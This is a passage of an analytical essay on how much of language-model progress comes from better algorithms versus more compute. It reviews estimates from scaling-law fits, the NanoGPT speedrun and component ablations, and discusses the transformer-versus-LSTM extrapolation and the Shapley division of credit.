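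The ninefold correction is probably too large. Whitfill describes it as a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of the models they studied. About 80% of the models whose compute they knew used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which a shallow scaling law and the steeper Chinchilla one are hard to tell apart. An earlier scaling law from OpenAI has an exponent close to theirs. The correction also changes the exponent but keeps the yearly trend from the original fit, and that trend would probably change too. It is safer to conclude only that the error could be large and in either direction. Whitfill recommends experiments, because researchers can then vary compute and methods independently.

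### Estimates from 2026

A competition called the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to such an experiment. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same eight chips, and the organisers record the design and training time of every winning entry. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyses these records and estimates that, with the model's size and training data held fixed, the compute required fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2.

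Both figures are clearly above 1.1×, and neither has Whitfill's problem, because the entrants did not choose their own compute budgets. But entrants tune their methods for this particular contest, and its founder expects that some of the tricks won't work on larger models. The model's fixed size also rules out gains that appear only at larger scale, which probably makes the competition understate progress at the frontier.

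Anson Ho reviewed the literature on gains from better methods in February 2026. Across the estimates, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and he thinks no single estimate deserves much trust. He still believes that progress has been fast, because different approaches agree on a rate of several times a year. He also cites a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

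Ho's best guess for training as a whole is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and he says it could change from one day to the next. It is higher than most of the pretraining estimates because it includes post-training, which nobody has measured properly. The only general figure Ho found for post-training was 3× a year, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. If it were right, multiplying it by 3× for pretraining would give 9×, close to Ho's guess.

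The most recent estimate is lower, at about 2.5× a year, with a range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. It comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026), which pools four earlier results. The main one concerns the cost of running models, not of training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the fall in the price of using openly available models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining 3× a year to better algorithms. Tadepalli uses the rate of efficiency progress to simulate whether AI systems doing research could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips or people. Knowing that rate would remove about 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%.

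These rates show how much credit better methods deserve only when compared with the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, and gives no matching rate for methods. Better methods have therefore contributed more than compute to the growth in effective compute only if they improved by more than 5× a year. The table compares the main estimates with this rate, on the logarithmic scale used above.

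| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Share of effective-compute growth from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's first-pass correction | Use of training data, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | 6% |
| Gundlach | One small model, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 23% |
| Tadepalli | Mix of running and training costs | 2.5× | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 41% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of task completed | 3.5× | 44% |
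| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's judgement) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 59% |

The estimates cover different periods and different kinds of progress, so the last column is only a rough comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year, which would be just below the break-even point. Ho's 80% interval runs from 30% to 71%, so it isn't settled even which contributed more. The estimates that cover only pretraining mostly favour compute. The case for methods is strongest if post-training has improved as fast as Ho suspects, but there is less evidence about post-training than about the rest.

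### Many innovations or a few?

A precise rate would also not show how many innovations produced the gain. A thousandfold gain could come from ten separate innovations that each gave a 2× improvement, or from a single change whose advantage grew as budgets did. These two cases suggest different things about how research succeeds.

The same ambiguity affects the yearly rate. Suppose the advantage of one new method doubles every time compute quadruples. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. At that pace, the method's advantage would double roughly every year, and an analyst who fitted a trend to the results would record algorithmic progress of 2× a year, even if nobody had invented anything since the method appeared. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute explains, in this way, much of what earlier work recorded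 as steady algorithmic progress.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues mostly used formulas that assume the same yearly gain for small and large models. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ between designs or change over time, so that newer methods could gain more from extra compute. The simpler formula predicted the held-out models slightly better, but the alternatives explained nearly as much of the variation, 88–91% against about 91%. These differences are too small for the published results of 231 models to show whether the field found many improvements or kept scaling up a few.

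## Which innovations account for the measured gains?

To find out whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones, researchers have to test the parts of each method separately. Gundlach and colleagues did this in small experiments on eight graphics chips. They built a modern transformer and swapped older parts back in, then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain by 2023: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on.

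Gundlach and colleagues first published the work in November 2025 and revised it in November 2026. They estimated the total gain at 6,930× in the first version and in the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, but at about 3,360× in the latest version. The 88% figure hardly changed because it is a share of the logarithm of the total, but the halving suggests that the total itself is uncertain.

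### Swapping old parts back in

The starting point was a transformer with the refinements that had become standard by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced these with older equivalents:

- **Normalization**, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size. The modern network rescales them before each step with a simple formula called RMSNorm. The older one rescales them afterwards with a formula called LayerNorm.
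- **Position encoding**, which tells the network the order of the tokens. The modern method rotates each token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. The older one adds a fixed pattern of sine waves.
- **The activation function**, a small calculation inside each layer. The modern choice is SwiGLU and the older one GeLU.
- **The learning-rate schedule**, which shrinks the size of the adjustments as training goes on. The two versions shrink it along different curves.
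- **The optimizer.** Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter, while the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of them.

After each swap, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The first version used a target loss of 5.3, about what a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP. Models at that loss are very weak, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

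Most of the changes gave gains of less than 2×. In the first version, the largest gains came from Adam and the new normalization method, at roughly 2× each.

The gains also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the full set of changes gave only 7.9×. Forethought notes a similar pattern in the first version, where the refinements that separate the modern transformer from its older-style counterpart should have given 3.5× but gave 1.3×. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes this as a sign that the old parts worked well together, as the new parts do. An old part put into a new network fits badly, so removing one refinement at a time exaggerates what each adds.

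Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers is likely to overstate their combined effect. A lab that adopts five improvements, each advertised at 1.5×, would expect 7.6× but could easily get half that.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google re-implemented many published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or came from people already working in that codebase, so the researchers suspected that gains depend heavily on implementation details.

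Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything, so they took some gains from the literature. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which multiply to a little under 10×. The gains from the ablations bring the total to less than 100× for small models, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the rest appeared only in larger models.

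### Training both designs at eight sizes

To check, they trained modern transformers, older-style transformers with the refinements reverted, and LSTMs on samples of C4, a large collection of web text. They trained each at eight widths, ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 11 million for the LSTMs.

Comparing designs across sizes can be misleading, because a setting that suits a small network may work badly for a large one. The problem is usually the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes, then fitted a trend to the results and used it to set the rate at every size. They searched equally for all three designs. They also trained each model on 40 tokens of text per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point.

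They then subtracted the floor, which they estimated at 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The fitted lines for the two transformers were almost parallel, so the refinements helped about equally at every size. Replacing Adam with SGD also left the slope nearly unchanged, although training became less stable.

The LSTM's line was clearly shallower. In the first version, the modern transformer was 6.28× more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26× more efficient at a loss of 4.4.

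### How two slopes produce a growing gain

A difference in slope turns into a growing gain by a short piece of algebra. Write the old method's excess loss as *a*_old × *C*^(−α_old) and the new method's as *a*_new × *C*^(−α_new), with the same floor under both. By the definition Gundlach and colleagues use, the new method on *C*/*f* FLOP matches the old method on *C* FLOP:

*a*_new × (*C*/*f*)^(−α_new) = *a*_old × *C*^(−α_old)

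Solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where *k* = (*a*_old/*a*_new)^(1/α_new) is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is *k* at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain rises with compute without limit.

The two gaps from the first version give an estimate of the LSTM's exponent. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 cuts the excess over the floor from 3.4 to 2.5, a ratio of 1.36. The first version's transformer has an exponent of 0.094, so it needs 1.36^(1/0.094), or about 26 times, as much compute to make this improvement. Over the same range, the LSTM goes from needing 6.28 times the transformer's compute to needing 26 times, a further factor of 4.1, so its own compute must grow about 109 times. Solving 109^α = 1.36 gives an exponent of about 0.066.

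Putting 0.066 and 0.094 into the formula gives a gain that grows as *C*^0.30, so every tenfold increase in compute doubles the transformer's advantage. The first version also reports that the advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year while compute budgets grow 4.2× a year. That works out at 2.2× for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the 2× estimated from the two gaps.

Forethought puts the first version's gap at about 28× at 10^17 FLOP, near the largest LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues put the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over five tenfold increases from there. If the gap doubles with each tenfold increase, it reaches roughly 1,000× at that scale. The published fits give figures of the same order of magnitude. The whole case for a large transformer effect depends on this extrapolation.

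The gain depends on whether *C* is the LSTM's or the transformer's compute budget. The formula above uses the LSTM's. Using the transformer's changes the power to α_new/α_old − 1, or about 0.43, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.7 instead of 2. Over five tenfold increases, the two conventions differ nearly fivefold. In the latest version, the formal definition uses the LSTM's budget, but the fitted curves roughly reproduce the published gains only if the 2023 budget is the transformer's.

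### The account for 2023

The older-style transformer in the next table is called a "Kaplan" transformer, after Jared Kaplan's 2020 scaling paper. That paper advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and comparatively little on more text. The Chinchilla team later showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction with the Chinchilla team's formula instead of running an experiment.

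| Step | First version | Latest version | Share of latest total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan transformer | 725× | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7× | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 6,930× | about 3,360× | 100% |
| Left over against 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× | |

The 2.6× gain for "everything else" is the product of 1.3× for the refinements together and 2× for mixture-of-experts models. It is small because the refinements overlap, and it does not include data or tokenizers.

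The first version also extended the calculation to 2025, where the total reached 21,400×. The LSTM-to-transformer step grew to 846× and the Chinchilla correction to nearly 10×, purely because budgets were larger.

These shares depend on where the count begins. If it begins with the Kaplan transformer instead of the LSTM, the gain by 2023 is 3.7 × 2.6, or a little under 10×, and the Chinchilla correction accounts for more than half of it on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a more extreme case in the first version, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever larger budgets. The series improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because their analysis treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×.

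The claim that most progress came from the transformer therefore applies to progress since the LSTM. The same experiments show much slower improvement in language-model methods between 2018 and 2023, with no single dominant cause.

Datasets and tokenizers account for most of the leftover 6.5× if the literature's figures for them are right. Those figures multiply to 4.8×, which leaves only about 1.4×. Byrnes doubts the tokenizer figure, though. He thinks it comes from comparing good practice with a tokenizer built from English text alone and then used on many languages, which no serious developer would do. A recent tokenizer compresses text only 0–15% better than the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

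The 22,000× figure is also uncertain. At the median rate that Ho and colleagues reported, it would be about 7,400×, only 2.2 times what Gundlach and colleagues explain. Ho and colleagues' interval is so wide that even reaching 20,000× would have only weakly confirmed the experiments, and the 6.5× shortfall is only weak evidence against them.

### How fragile is the extrapolation?

The experiments set out to explain an estimate by Anson Ho. He finds them persuasive about the general mechanism, but in his article for Epoch AI he objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP. He adds that whether an innovation depends on scale might itself depend on which scales researchers look at, and he would like to see the experiment repeated with far larger models.

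Small changes in the fitted exponents greatly change the transformer's estimated advantage. Over five tenfold steps, moving the LSTM's exponent from 0.066 to 0.071 cuts that advantage nearly in half, and moving it to 0.061 nearly doubles it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study of transformers by Porian and colleagues, in which the fitted exponents varied by more than this, from 0.092 to 0.106, depending on the set-up. A change of about 0.006 in the LSTM's exponent would be enough to account for the whole fall from 725× to 352× between the two versions.

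The answer would hold even if the estimates were far off in the other direction. The two-innovation explanation would fail altogether only if the LSTM's exponent were close to the transformer's, which is unlikely because the gap between the two architectures quadruples between two losses within the experiments. Even if the LSTM-to-transformer gain were a tenth of its published size, it would be 35×, still the largest item in the table and about 61% of the total on a log scale.

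The total gain is larger at larger training budgets. Going by the trend, a notable model in 2023 may have used about 10^22 FLOP, but the leading labs used far more, and Chinchilla had used about 6 × 10^23 the year before. At that budget, the gain over the LSTM would be about three times larger. The 3,360× figure therefore describes the typical notable model, so it is fair to compare with Ho and colleagues' data, but it understates the gain at the frontier.

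Two other estimates provide a partial check of the extrapolation at intermediate scale. The first version's curves imply a gain of about 91× from the transformer at the compute budgets of 2017, the year it was invented. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate for the same transition was 60×, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 20–50× from published translation results. The extrapolated figure is only 1.5 to 4.5 times the other two, though the three methods have little in common. No comparable check exists for 2023, because nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP.

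### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

A more serious concern is that the LSTM may have performed worse because nobody had tuned it properly. Researchers have spent years and large budgets learning to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gap or change the slope.

They took their LSTM's settings mostly from a 2017 study by Melis and colleagues, done before transformers became dominant. They used a single layer, which did better than two at the smallest and largest sizes they tried. Their one important change was to switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it does not memorise a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout hurt performance. Removing it from an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9,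 a big improvement given how slowly loss falls with compute. Other inherited settings might be just as far off.

In the first version, both designs read text in stretches of 128 tokens, but the LSTM traced its errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common shortcut for this kind of network. This gave it less opportunity to learn connections between distant words. Gundlach and colleagues do not report how much this hurt the LSTM's performance, though it would take little compute to measure.

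A new method can seem better than an old one only because the old one was run with the wrong settings. For years researchers thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small gap once the settings were right. Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer with SGD when they processed more than 128 text samples at a time.

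In their defence, they point out that their transformer's exponent agrees with Porian and colleagues' and that their results match those of Melis and colleagues. This shows that they implemented both designs adequately by the standards of the literature, but not that the literature had found the best LSTM. They also left out LSTM variants that appeared after 2018, which makes sense when the question is what researchers gave up in 2017. We would need a different experiment to learn how much of the gap several years of work on LSTMs could have closed.

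All of these doubts point the same way. Better tuning of the LSTM could only reduce the transformer's share.

### What the experiments leave out

The lack of experiments on training data may be a serious limitation. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers generally think data affects the exponents of scaling laws, so its effects could compound as those of architecture do. In the one large comparison they cite, most common web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

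They did not test mixture-of-experts models either, and their flat 2× estimate of the gain is probably too low. Forethought cites later studies in which the gain is much larger than 2× and grows with compute. Using those results would raise the total and make mixture-of-experts a third scale-dependent innovation.

They also scaled the refinements only as a package. The scaling curves of the modern and older-style transformers were nearly parallel, so the benefit of any single refinement is unlikely to depend strongly on scale, unless the effects of two refinements cancel out. But a commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that small experiments could easily miss benefits that appear only in big models, and Byrnes agreed that some inaccuracies were likely. Experiments on 128-token texts, for instance, cannot test methods that let a model handle very long documents.

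The strongest complaint in that discussion was that the ablations covered too few innovations. Another commenter counted six and listed more than a dozen others in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. These include a compressed form of attention, new ways of balancing the load between experts, and the optimizer Muon, which the commenter estimated gives a gain of about 2× by itself.

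One of the paper's authors replied that the experiments and the estimate they were meant to explain both stop in the first half of 2023. The team knew about Muon, compressed attention, long-context methods and reinforcement learning and thought them important, but left them out because they came later. The reply is fair, since the experiments were meant to explain only that estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023. But it means the 88% does not describe progress since then.

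Byrnes had guessed that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, came to 3–5×. After the exchange, he raised this to about 10×, or roughly 30% a year. The new estimate combines about 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2× for tricks they did not cover. It is still far below the usual estimates of 3× a year, but the critics' list does not seem to justify a higher figure.

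### A second way of sorting the innovations

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts a partly different set of methods by whether they need large amounts of compute to produce gains. Most of its estimates of those gains come from the papers that introduced the methods. For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used the original translation experiments. The best rival system for English to French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20×. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks that together took 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 50×. The second comparison favors the transformer, because combining several networks multiplies the compute for a modest improvement.

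They class the transformer, mixture-of-experts models (7–11×) and sparse attention (4.8–7×) as dependent on compute. Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier tokens, which saves much computation on long texts. They class rotary position encoding (1.7×), layer normalization (1.67×) and FlashAttention (1× by a strict count of operations, 2–4× in practice) as helping at any scale. The biggest gains are in the compute-dependent group, as Gundlach and colleagues also found.

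Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the methods by adding each to small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. One of the methods, multi-query attention, saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculation. The researchers trained every model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to match the unmodified one. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

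| Method | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| FlashAttention | compute-independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
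| The last three together | compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as support for their scheme, since the compute-dependent methods did badly in the smaller model and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. The support is weak because the two sizes differ by little more than a factor of two, neither method beat the baseline, and the researchers did not compare the transformer with anything.

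The compute-independent methods did not fit their label either. Their gains shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain from all three fell by about half. By the strict definition, a gain that changes with compute in either direction is scale-dependent. If the decline continued, these methods would help very little in a large model. However, the runs lasted only about a twelfth of the 600,000 steps that the full-size model needs, so the decline may partly reflect unfinished training.

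Some of the figures for the compute-dependent methods are inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified model. Under the researchers' definition, a method that gets below the target loss within the same number of steps should score at least 1×, but they report 0.96×. Multi-query attention has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind.

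The two sets of experiments disagree about how much the gains from different innovations overlap. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×, so they barely overlapped. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, nearly two-thirds of the predicted gain disappeared. This may be because Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to an old network, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a new one, whose remaining parts had been chosen to work together.

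Sanderson and colleagues observe that all the compute-dependent methods they examined change the attention mechanism, and they speculate that this may explain why the gains from those methods grow with compute. Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares each token with every earlier one. Mixture-of-experts models do not fit this pattern well because, by the researchers' own description, they usually replace the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The researchers allow that the link to attention could be a coincidence, since so much of the field's effort has gone into attention.

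## When an innovation pays off only at scale, does the credit go to the idea or the compute?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If they are right, a lab that has already switched to transformers can increase its measured gain over the LSTM just by buying more chips. That makes it hard to divide credit for the gain between the people who thought of the transformer and the people who paid for the chips.

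### One switch, then seven years of scaling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a simplified history in which transformers are *N* times more efficient than LSTMs for models of 2018 size and 10*N* times more efficient for models of 2025 size. Developers switch to transformers in 2018, then spend seven years scaling up without changing the algorithms. Byrnes argues that the method Ho and colleagues used would still record an extra 10× of algorithmic progress between 2018 and 2025. He puts that at 50% a year, but tenfold over seven years is closer to 39%. He thinks the well-known eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology".

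The artifact appears only if the performance target moves. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer reaches a loss of 4.4 with 26 times less compute than their LSTM. In Byrnes's history, the compute needed for that loss falls 26-fold in 2018 and does not fall again. For a harder target it falls further, perhaps several hundredfold, but also only once. A researcher who tracked a single target, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition, would see one jump and then a flat line. The steady climb appears when researchers move to harder targets as models improve and read the successively larger jumps as a trend.

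A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the fit by Ho and colleagues would make this mistake. Their data after 2018 include models of many sizes and dates, so if later transformers did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. That would be right if the fit covered only transformers, but its main version uses the same exponents for every model, including LSTMs. Suppose the true exponent for compute is 0.066 for LSTMs and 0.094 for transformers, and the fit settles on 0.080. The fit then understates how much compute helps transformers and attributes the difference to the passage of time. With compute growing 4.2× a year, this would appear as algorithmic progress of about 29% a year. Versions of the fit with separate exponents did nearly as well, so the data can't rule this out. Byrnes replied that he was not accusing anyone of a mistake, only pointing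 out that people easily misread the result of this procedure.

Anson Ho largely accepts the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that methods become 10× more efficient each year, so the newer model's should be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data and the scaling up of a few innovations explain much of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. One reason is that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which dependence on scale does not explain well.

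Byrnes's own sanity check shows that at least some of the progress since 2018 was real. Nanochat, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a transformer like GPT-2 and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of the fall, better learning algorithms for 5×, hardware-specific optimization for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Without the cheaper hardware, about 100× remains, or nearly 2× a year. On this split, the learning algorithms alone improved by only about 26% a year. The split is a guess he made to see whether his account could fit the facts.

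### Progress measured against which method?

The choice of reference algorithm matters as much as the choice of target. Gundlach and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts series that improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token.

The third answer, for the Kaplan transformer, depends on scale. According to the formula in the first version of the paper, the gain from correcting the balance is 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 7.3× at 10^23. If budgets grow 4.2× a year, these gains imply the yearly rates in the middle rows of the table.

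| Reference algorithm | Measured yearly improvement of the same models |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Kaplan transformer, budgets of 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP | about 12% |
| Kaplan transformer, budgets of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | about 61% |
| Dense transformer | 0% |

If the mixture-of-experts advantage grows with compute instead of staying at 2×, the zero becomes a positive number, but the four rates still disagree.

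An LSTM is a sensible reference for explaining how language models got from 2012 to today, but a lab that wants to know whether this year's research helped should compare with last year's recipe. A rate measured for one purpose can mislead when used for another. Forethought's example is a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, which would gradually make the cap ineffective, so they want to restrict research on algorithms as well. But if much of the 3× came from growing budgets, a cap would slow the decline by itself, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

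### Holding compute at 10^18 FLOP

The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper implies an efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every seven months. James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's notes, estimates that the gain would have been only 155×, a doubling about every 13 months, if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of the measured progress.

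Nearly all of the remaining gain still comes from the switch to the transformer. The refinements and mixture-of-experts models together give 2.6×, and the Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing at 10^18 FLOP. Without the switch, the gains come to about 2.8× over eight years, or 14% a year.

The 155× figure is uncertain. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper estimates total progress of only 20× at 10^18 FLOP. That looks too low, because on their fitted curves the transformer has a 26× advantage over the LSTM at a loss that the LSTM reaches with less than 10^18 FLOP, even before counting any gain from mixture-of-experts models.

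Tillman points out that the 13-month figure applies only to this amount of compute. The same version of the paper gives totals for two larger compute budgets, and the next table spreads them over the same eight years. The paper counts no innovation after 2023, so the totals differ only because of the budgets.

| Budget held fixed throughout | Gain over the LSTM by 2025 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
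| 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 13 months |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a typical notable model in 2023) | 6,930× | 7.5 months |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP (the same trend in 2025) | 21,400× | 6.7 months |

The figure in the last row would be the same if every lab had been able to spend 2 × 10^23 FLOP since 2017, although it is usually described as the result of growing budgets. It compares two methods at one amount of compute, regardless of how labs reached that amount. If budgets had been that large all along, most of the gain would have arrived in one jump when labs adopted the transformer, and most of the rest when they corrected the balance between model size and training text. The doubling times are averages over a few jumps, which growing budgets spread over many years.

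### Did compute do the work?

The argument for crediting compute is that the gains disappear without it, but they disappear only at tiny budgets. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 6× at 10^15 FLOP. If it halves with every tenfold cut in compute, the LSTM catches up somewhere between 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP, which a modern AI chip performs in a fraction of a second. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites speech-model work by Droppo and Elibol (2021) as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for its finding that transformers improve faster with scale. So a crossover probably exists, but no serious language model trains anywhere near it.

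Statistical evidence from recent models appears to favour compute more strongly. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared across the field and each company's own advantages, then divided the credit among them with the Shapley method. At the frontier, scale alone explained 80–90% of performance.

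We can learn little about the transformer from that result, because nearly all language models from those years are transformers. A method that every model shares cannot explain why some models do better than others, so it gets no credit in this kind of study, however much it contributed. Including a few large LSTMs in the sample would have raised the share credited to methods. The 80–90% applies to differences between labs' transformers after the switch.

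Compute might also deserve credit for the discovery itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a member of the team behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer doesn't fit this conclusion neatly, because one successful training run of its basic version used little compute by the standards of the time, less than a twentieth of what its best rival needed. But the published figures exclude the failed experiments during its development.

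### Did the idea do the work?

The case for crediting the idea rests on how well an LSTM would have done with the same compute. On the first version's fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for 2023, would reach a loss of about 3.2. A transformer reaches that loss with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, close to what the larger of the two original transformers used in 2017. By this estimate, six years of growth in compute without the switch would have brought the field roughly to where the transformer started. The estimate depends on the same long extrapolation of the LSTM's curve as the total gains do.

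A harder problem for this argument is that someone else might soon have had the idea. Tillman suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM, perhaps by 100× instead of 1,000×, so someone would soon find it. Byrnes similarly argues that the Kaplan error lasted until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that people then found it fairly quickly. If they are right, the transformer's inventors deserve credit for how much sooner it arrived, but growing compute would have led others to it anyway.

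Compute budgets also might not have grown as they did without the transformer. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,600 times as much compute with the transformer's exponent of 0.094, and about 36,000 times as much with the LSTM's 0.066. Investors would therefore have had much less reason to pay for larger LSTMs. None of these studies estimates how large training runs would have become without the transformer, but a counterfactual that gives LSTMs the real budgets of 2023 probably credits compute with too much.

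### Counting in different orders

If each contribution depends on the other, the division of credit depends on which one an analyst counts first. The same fitted curves roughly illustrate this, using only the switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer and the increase in compute from 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The entries are estimated losses, so lower is better.

| | 10^18 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
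|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.33 | 3.20 |
| Modern transformer | 3.68 | 2.63 |

Measured in effective compute, with the LSTM as the reference, the transformer and extra compute look like strong complements. Together, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the 13,000-fold increase in compute that labs paid for are worth about an 85-million-fold increase in LSTM compute. If the extra compute is counted first, it is credited with a factor of 13,000, and the switch then adds a factor of about 6,500. If the switch is counted first, it is credited with a factor of only about 120, and the extra compute, now spent on transformers, adds a factor of about 720,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the gain is 52% in the first order and 74% in the second.

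Measured in loss, the split of credit hardly depends on whether compute or the switch from LSTM to transformer is counted first. Of the total improvement of 1.70 points, compute accounts for 1.13 if counted first and 1.05 if counted second, a little over 60% either way. The switch helps slightly less at the larger budget, 0.57 points against 0.65. The transformer's advantage grows when measured by how much compute an LSTM would need to catch up, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a smaller gap in loss can still take more compute to close.

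Nobody knows whether effective compute or loss better tracks what people want from a model, since a small fall in loss near the floor may matter more than a larger one far above it. Averaging over the orders in which the idea and the compute could be added, as the Shapley method does, credits compute with about 63% of the improvement in effective compute and 64% of the improvement in loss. These figures agree partly by luck, and an average does not show what would have happened if labs had lacked either the idea or the chips.

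### Which account each side needs

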